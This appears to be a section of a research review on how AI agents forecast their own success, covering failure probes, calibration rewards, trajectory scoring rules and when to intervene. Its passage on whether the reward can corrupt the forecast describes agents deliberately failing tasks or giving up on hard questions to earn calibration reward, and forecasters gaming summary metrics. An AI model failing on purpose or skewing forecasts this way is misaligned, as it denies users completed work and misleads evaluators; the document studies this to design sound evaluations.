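Both hidden-state methods summarise a whole run, so the results don't show how early a forecast is possible. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of a run. After one round of TextCraft, a crafting game, the probes predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. When the target was to let 90% of the successful runs finish, stopping the runs that looked most likely to fail saved up to 60% of the tokens.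 Predictors that used only the agent's visible behaviour saved fewer tokens.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

The third approach is to have the agent state a forecast c and reward it by 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true success probability given the history is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p + 2pc − c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

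Only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the honest forecast earns the most.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of reward for single answers. A model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

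They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. It got 62.1% of the test questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. A version rewarded only for correctness got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37. On six other question sets, the ECE was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 without training. A second model of the same size, trained to judge the correctness-only version's answers, came fairly close to the new reward's results, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets.

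Xuan and colleagues adapted the reward to agents that use tools, but still scored confidence in the final answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead asked for a forecast at every step and scored each one against the outcome of the whole run.

The first experiments used recorded runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The agent attempted each task once, and the runs were split into roughly 1,000 training examples per environment. The table gives the AUROC over all steps of held-out runs.

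| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Agent's forecast after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step count and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained forecast with the effect of step count and length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On ALFWorld and TextWorld, counting steps and tokens gives a better ranking than training the agent. WebShop is the exception, but that result depends on about 20 successes. The last row shows that training still helped, since the same correction leaves the untrained agent's forecasts near chance, at 0.48 to 0.53.

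Hathidara also tried several scoring formulas on WebShop, including the absolute difference, which rewards exaggeration. The formulas produced statistically indistinguishable AUROCs. This is weak evidence that the choice of formula doesn't matter, because AUROC measures only ranking.

In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each sampled task. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, all of them also rewarding success. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only about 5% of the steps belonged to successful runs, and the trained agents' Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 are no better than those from always predicting that rate.

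Early forecasts were more useful after training. Before training, 49% of the most confident tenth of forecasts from the first three steps came from successful runs. After training, 56% to 66% did.

The rewards in this experiment were not strictly proper. Two of the four included a small bonus, 0.4c(1 − c), to keep the forecast c away from 0 and 1. Adding this bonus to the plain Brier reward moves the optimal forecast from the true probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 18%. The two agents trained with the bonus had a mean forecast of 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the other two, so the bonus may explain much of their remaining overconfidence.

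### Comparing attempts at the same task

A predictor can rank runs well by detecting hard tasks, by detecting attempts that are going badly, or by using run length, since failed runs last longer. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) describes an agent that solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task. Similarly, the confidence scores separated famous people from obscure ones without separating right claims from wrong ones.

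A within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. An agent can still score well if its forecasts simply fall as a run gets longer. In ALFWorld, the step number alone gave a within-task AUROC of 0.75. To remove this effect, Hathidara compares forecasts made at the same step of the same task.

| AUROC in ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four rewards |
|---|---|---|
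| All tasks, first forecast | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Only the first row shows a clear gain. The trained agents could predict from the start which tasks they were likely to fail, but they did not become detectably better at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. Each before-and-after test of this within-task ability used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures in both conditions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

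In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 on the tasks available for comparison. But the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.51, and a control agent rewarded for stating its forecast in the right format reached 0.52. The calibration reward may therefore not have caused the gain.

Much larger datasets support the same conclusion. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed 67,074 coding runs by a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. With weaker Llama models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In a third collection, they predicted each run's outcome from the same agent's other attempts at the task. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.89. Adding features of the full run raised it to 0.92 but did not improve the Brier score.

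Given these results, the early probes' AUROC of 0.86 after one round could largely reflect task difficulty, and much of the 60% saving could come from abandoning tasks that the agent would rarely solve. A tester could get some of that saving by not starting those tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fixed the token budget and counted solved tasks, stopping runs early helped only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

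### How many labelled runs

A few hundred runs are enough to train a small predictor, but a predictor trained on fewer runs should use only a few features. On the 165 GAIA runs, HTC with all 48 features had a Brier score of 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%. The reduced version kept about five features and scored 0.233. On the 200 Bash tasks, HTC also did worse than the constant forecast for one of the three models. Zhang and colleagues found that larger neural networks trained on 100 to 400 runs were less accurate than HTC and their results varied much more.

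Guaranteeing that a stopping rule rarely ends successful runs takes more labelled runs. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that her rule lets at least 98% of successful runs finish. Even if the rule stops none of the successes in her test sample, she needs 149 of them, because a rule that stops 2% of successes would pass such a test 4.9% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹). Raising the share that must finish to 99% takes 299 successes. Ruan and colleagues point out that these numbers don't depend on how good the predictor is. If an agent succeeds on a fifth of its runs, collecting 299 successes takes about 1,500 labelled runs.

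The tester also needs repeated runs of each task to find out whether a predictor can tell successful attempts from failed ones, as well as easy tasks from hard ones. Many of these runs will be uninformative because every attempt at the task has the same outcome. When two models attempted each of 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times, only 41% of the tasks for one model and 35% for the other had both a success and a failure.

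Reinforcement learning used more data. The live ALFWorld training took 2,880 runs on a pool of 45 tasks, though the environment labelled them automatically.

### When the tasks or the agent change

A predictor can still rank runs well on new tasks when its calibration there is poor. Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was 0.645, about the same as that of a predictor trained on the exam itself (0.644), but its ECE was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the other predictor. This is presumably because HTC was trained on tasks where the agent usually succeeds. Recalibrating it on a modest number of labelled runs from the new tasks should correct much of that error.

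Training a predictor on SimpleQA worked as well for HotpotQA as training it on HotpotQA, but for GPQA it lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.63 and tripled the ECE. A predictor trained on seven benchmarks had a lower ECE on GAIA than one trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), but a worse Brier score.

These transfers changed the tasks but not the model. A new model may produce quite different token probabilities, and there is no reason to expect a probe fitted to one model's hidden states to work on another's. Ruan and colleagues say that after a shift in the data, a tester needs new labels for the probe, its thresholds and any guarantee. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model trained to state its own confidence may generalise better because its forecasts have to keep up with its changing ability during training. Their model's ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.21, which was better than the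 alternatives but seven times its ECE on HotpotQA.

### Can the reward corrupt the forecast?

An agent influences the outcome it forecasts, so it can make a forecast of failure come true by failing on purpose. Suppose a coding agent has a 40% chance of fixing a crash. If the reward is only 1 − (c − Y)², the agent earns 0.76 on average when it tries to fix the crash and reports 40%. If it breaks the program and reports 0%, it earns 1, because its forecast is perfectly calibrated even though it failed the task.

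*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with single answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone got almost every question wrong. Adding 1 for a right answer removed the problem, as the p² formula predicts. But doubling the weight of the Brier term changed the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Giving up with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model should give up on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another.

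Even at the safe weight, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one when both have a confidence of 0. Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a reward that gives at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. More cautiously, Raghu and colleagues recommend using a proper score to train confidence predictors while the agent's behaviour stays fixed, and advise against making it the only reward in reinforcement learning.

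The live ALFWorld agents showed no sign of failing on purpose. Their success rates were between 19% and 20%, compared with 20% before training.

Training can also spoil other signals. Before training on recorded runs, the average entropy of the agent's next-token probabilities predicted success better than its stated forecast did, with an AUROC of 0.67 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop. After training, the AUROC fell below chance, to 0.40 and 0.43, so the agent tended to choose its words with more certainty on steps from failing runs. Hathidara attributes this to the training making the agent's choices less varied, and the reward for copying recorded actions may have contributed. A tester who used token probabilities as an independent check would have to test them again after training.

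Neither hidden-state study rewarded an agent for getting a good score from its own probe, so their results don't show whether such a probe would stay accurate if an agent had a reason to mislead it.

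## Scoring forecasts made during a run

An agent that forecasts its chance of success after every step produces many probabilities, but there is only one outcome to check them against. Suppose its forecasts are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and the run then fails. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.30. Scoring only the lowest forecast gives 0.04, which makes the agent appear to have predicted the failure, even though anyone who read the second forecast would have let the run continue.

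*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to its last, average or lowest confidence, then computes the ECE and Brier score over runs. The paper's reason for using the lowest is that a run is only as reliable as its most uncertain step. That makes some sense when each confidence is about a separate step. But each new forecast for the whole run replaces the previous one, so a low forecast at step 3 no longer matters if the agent solves the problem at step 4.

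The choice of summary can also change which method looks best. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that kept a record of its earlier doubts with one that also reconsidered an action when its confidence was low. The simpler agent had the better ECE when runs were scored by their last confidence (0.109 against 0.174), but the worse ECE when they were scored by their lowest (0.104 against 0.093).

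### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu and colleagues score every forecast instead. Their Trajectory Proper Score is

TPS = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

where F_t is the forecast after step t, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and S is any strictly proper score. The weights w are positive, and the tester fixes them in advance. With squared errors and equal weights, the failed run above scores 0.30. By default, the paper gives early steps more weight, because an early warning leaves more time to act. For three steps the weights are then 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the run scores 0.35.

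Honest forecasts give the best expected total score because each forecast affects only its own step's score. As with a single forecast, the expected score at each step is best only when F_t equals q_t, the true chance of success given the history. Since every weight is positive, a forecast that differs from q_t always worsens the expected total, and forecasts at other steps can't make up for it. The proof doesn't require the steps to be independent.

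Reducing a run's forecasts to one number removes this property. In an example from the paper, the true chance of success is 0.5 after the first step, then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. The table compares an honest forecaster with two dishonest ones.

| Forecasts | ECE of the average | ECE of the lowest | ECE of the last | Mean squared error, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.230 |
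| Exaggerates the news: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Starts out certain: 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 |

Averaging the forecasts makes the honest forecaster look miscalibrated, because its average is 0.6 when the true chance has risen to 0.7. The forecaster that exaggerates averages exactly 0.7 and gets a perfect ECE. Taking the lowest forecast rewards the forecaster that starts out certain, because its first forecast never counts. Scoring only the last forecast doesn't penalise honesty, but it lets the agent report anything before the end. Only the score over both steps ranks the honest forecaster first.

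Weights that add up to 1 within each run can reward dishonest forecasts when runs differ in length. Raghu and colleagues use such weights, and they note that the proof applies to runs of a fixed length. Suppose half of all runs succeed after two steps and the other half fail after ten. With equal weights within each run, the first forecast has a weight of 1/2 in a successful run and 1/10 in a failed one. The first forecast with the best expected score is then 0.83, although the true chance of success is 0.50. A tester can avoid this by giving step t the same weight in every run. Long runs then have more influence on the total, but dishonest forecasts don't improve the expected score.

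### What AUROC misses

Raghu and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters, using an agent built on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. The agent completed 201 runs on τ²-bench and succeeded in 44% of them, but its stated forecasts were mostly 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling changed these to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

This changed the AUROC by about 0.01, or 0.3 standard errors. The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, improved by 5.67 nats, or 43 standard errors. A tester who looked only at AUROC would have seen almost no difference between forecasts that were far too high and forecasts that were about right on average.

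The 5.67 nats is partly an artefact of the logarithmic rule. A forecast of exactly 1 would have an infinite penalty in a failed run, so the researchers capped forecasts at 0.999999, which limits the penalty to 13.8 nats. A cap of 0.99 would have limited it to 4.6. The Brier score needs no cap, and it also improved a lot, from 0.543 to 0.243. But always forecasting 44% would have scored 0.247, so recalibration made the forecasts usable as probabilities without making them very informative. On two sets of questions that the agent answered by searching Wikipedia, the recalibrated forecasts were again only slightly better than a constant forecast, scoring 0.128 against the constant's 0.133 on one set and 0.242 against 0.243 on the other.

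### Runs that hit the step limit

Some runs end before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. In the WebShop experiment, the agent made 500 attempts, each limited to 30 steps. It finished 163, reached the limit in 145, and ended the other 192 early because its output was malformed.

The researchers set aside the malformed runs, which left 308. Scoring only the finished runs would discard 47% of the sample, as Raghu, Pandey and Pandey point out in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. The unfinished runs lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of 9.9 for the finished ones, and probably involved harder tasks. The agent's average forecast was almost the same in both groups.

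How to score these runs depends on the event. For success within 30 steps, a run that reaches the limit has failed, and its outcome label is 0. For success with as many steps as the agent needs, the outcome is unknown. The tester then needs q, the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued, and she scores each forecast as

q × (score if the run succeeds) + (1 − q) × (score if it fails)

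Suppose an agent forecasts 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 before the limit stops it. The mean squared error would be 0.097 after a success and 0.497 after a failure. If q is 0.25, the run scores 0.25 × 0.097 + 0.75 × 0.497 = 0.397.

She can estimate q by restarting stopped runs, as Raghu and colleagues did on HotpotQA, or by training a model on runs with known outcomes. That model must be separate from the forecaster she is testing, because otherwise the forecaster would influence its own score.

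The method assumes that, given the history so far, whether a run is stopped is unrelated to how it would have ended, and that the limit doesn't depend on how the run is going. A fixed step limit meets these conditions, but a monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless does not. Stopping on malformed output also violates them, because such output may be a sign that the agent is struggling, so the researchers excluded the 192 malformed runs. But those are 38% of all attempts, and a customer would count them as failures. If the event being forecast is a correct purchase within the limit, the tester can label the malformed runs as failures and keep the whole sample.

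A tester who has no estimate of q may set it to 0. The best forecast is then the chance of succeeding before the limit. Suppose an agent would eventually succeed in 60% of runs, but a third of those successes would come after the limit. Its best forecast is 0.40, which is correct for success within the limit but 20 percentage points too low for eventual success.

Setting q to 0 also favours low forecasts. On WebShop, counting the stopped runs as failures raised the average logarithmic score of the recalibrated forecasts from −0.816 to −0.657, where higher is better. These forecasts averaged 0.38, so they scored well when nearly half the sample counted as failures. A predictor based on token probabilities averaged 0.70, and its score fell by 2.07. On HotpotQA, where restarts gave an average q of 0.24, setting q to 0 overstated the recalibrated forecasts' score by 0.105 nats.

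### Calibration at each step

A proper score combines calibration and informativeness in one number, so a tester who wants to know whether the forecasts run too high or too low must also measure calibration directly. Lin and colleagues extend ECE to whole runs by pairing every forecast with the outcome of its run, binning the pairs by forecast, and averaging the gaps as usual. They call each scored forecast a checkpoint and the measure trajectory-checkpoint ECE. A tester can use only some of the steps, as long as she chooses them without regard to the forecasts.

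Pooling the steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 0.5 chance of success, and 60 of its 100 runs succeed. Fifty runs last until step 10, and only 15 of those succeed. If the tester scores the forecasts at steps 1 and 10 together, 75 of the 150 belong to successful runs, so the checkpoint ECE is 0. But the forecasts are 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 10.

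Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for each step, among the runs that reach it. They recommend reporting each step's ECE, signed gap and number of remaining runs. The signed gap is especially useful late in a run, when few runs are left, because ECE tends to be too high in small samples. In a simulation of their HotpotQA data, even a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step typically had a worst-step ECE 2.2 times its pooled ECE, so the real agent's ratio of 2.3 is unremarkable. But the agent's signed gap moved from clear underconfidence to clear overconfidence, the drift described earlier.

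The tester should group forecasts by step number, counted from the start of the run, rather than by the fraction of the run completed. On HotpotQA, the two groupings gave opposite results for early forecasts, which were too low at step 1 but too high in the first quarter of the run. Only runs of at least four steps have a forecast in their first quarter, and most of those runs failed.

 

A tester can also check forecasts against one another. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that a series of forecasts for one outcome is calibrated exactly when it has the martingale property described earlier, and proposes a statistical test for that property. For example, among agent runs with a forecast of 0.70 at step 5, the forecasts at step 6 should average 0.70. If a run ends before its step 6 forecast, its outcome is used instead. If the average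 is 0.60, the agent either got one of the two forecasts wrong or failed to use information it had at step 5.

Error bars have to account for the outcome shared by forecasts from the same run. The HotpotQA data contain 954 forecasts but only 300 runs, so Lin and colleagues resample whole runs rather than single forecasts. For ALFWorld, they resample whole games because the agents played each game several times. They also refit any recalibration in each resample, which widened the 95% interval for checkpoint ECE on the recalibrated HotpotQA forecasts from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

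### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues compare every forecast with a logistic regression whose only input is the current step number, because step counts alone can predict success well.

The baseline must not use the final length of the run, because length can reveal the outcome. On HotpotQA, adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. On ALFWorld, successful runs end early and failed ones usually continue to the 50-step limit, so the final length almost completely reveals the outcome. Adding it there lowered the step-number baseline's Brier score for Qwen3.5-9B by 0.165, from a starting value of 0.168. A tester who trains a predictor on finished runs can accidentally include this information, for instance by using the fraction of the run completed as an input.

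The table compares the baseline with the agents' stated forecasts, before and after isotonic regression. This method recalibrates the forecasts by using labelled runs to fit a curve that never decreases.

| Model and task | Forecast | Checkpoint ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.59 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.59 |
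| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.53 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.55 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.29 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps beat both models' stated forecasts on all three measures. On HotpotQA, the stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did but were worse as probabilities, and neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, runs were so short and uniform that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated forecasts ranked runs significantly better, but their checkpoint ECE was 0.248. Each agent and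 task therefore has to be tested separately to see whether the agent's forecasts contain information beyond its step count.

Llama's recalibrated forecasts have the lowest ECE in the table, but they don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Its original forecasts tended to be higher in failed runs, and the recalibration curve can't slope downward to reverse that order. The best fit is therefore a flat line at 11%, the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. A constant forecast of 11% would get the same Brier score, 0.098.

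Recalibration looks more successful on HotpotQA, where it cut the pooled checkpoint ECE from 0.125 to 0.028. But the forecasts at steps 4, 5 and 6 were still too high by 0.26, 0.32 and 0.41, and the error at step 6 was larger than before recalibration. These three steps supplied only 99 of the 954 forecasts, so they had little effect on the pooled ECE.

A single recalibration curve can't fix this, because it applies the same correction to equal forecasts at every step. The agent's average forecast was nearly the same at steps 1 and 6, although runs that reached step 6 rarely succeeded. Recalibrating with both the forecast and the step number as inputs should help, but few runs last long enough to provide data for fitting the late steps.

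More labels mainly improve calibration. With 25 labelled HotpotQA runs, recalibration reduced the ECE in about three-quarters of the resamples, and with 200 it nearly always did. Even 200 labelled runs didn't improve the ranking of runs.

### The gain from intervening

Whether to intervene depends on the gain from intervening, which Lin and colleagues define as the expected value of the result with the intervention minus the expected value without it. A calibrated forecast alone isn't enough to make this decision, because a mistake may be easy to undo or permanent.

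Suppose the web-shop agent is about to edit a file in one run and email a customer in another, with a 30% risk of failure in each. Success is worth 10. A bad edit is worth 0 because it can be undone, but a wrong email is worth −40 because it can't be recalled. A human review subtracts 3 from a run's value and turns 80% of failures into successes.

| | Edit a file | Email a customer |
|---|---|---|
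| Risk of failure | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected value of continuing | 7.0 | −5.0 |
| Expected value with a review | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Gain from the review | −0.6 | +9.0 |

The review is worthwhile for the email but not for the edit. Reviewing the edit would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 37.5%, while for the email the threshold is 7.5%. A tester who sets one threshold for both will either waste reviews on edits or let through too many bad emails. Timing also matters, because once the agent has sent the email, a review can't prevent the damage, so the gain is −3 however accurate the forecast is.

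The example assumes that a review never causes a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), which tested a language-model critic that interrupts agents during their runs, reports that real interventions often do. Suppose a warning prevents failure in 20% of the runs that would have failed and causes it in 10% of those that would have succeeded. If an agent normally succeeds 30% of the time, warning it in every run raises its success rate by 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 11 percentage points. If it normally succeeds 80% of the time, the same warnings lower its success rate by 4 points.

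The experiments followed this pattern. Interrupting agents that usually succeeded always made them worse, sometimes drastically. Interrupting agents that usually failed helped them, but even an idealised critic added only about 1 to 3 points. A small pilot measured how often warnings rescued runs and how often they ruined them, and correctly predicted from this whether warnings would help overall.

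A pilot of this kind is probably the most practical way to estimate the gain, because no single run can show what would have happened under the other choice. The tester can randomly choose which runs get the intervention and compare the results. She should also turn off automatic stopping while she measures calibration, because otherwise she won't see how the runs stopped because of their forecasts would have ended.

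### What to report

- The event, including the step limit, and the source of the outcome labels.
- How many runs finished, hit the limit or broke off, and how each group was scored.
- A proper score over all steps, with weights fixed in advance, next to the scores of a constant forecast and a step-number baseline.
- Checkpoint ECE with its bins, and AUROC both overall and within tasks.
- The signed gap at each step, with the number of runs remaining.
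- Intervals from resampling whole runs, or whole tasks if the agent repeated them, with any recalibration refitted each time.
- If the forecasts trigger an action, the results with and without that action.
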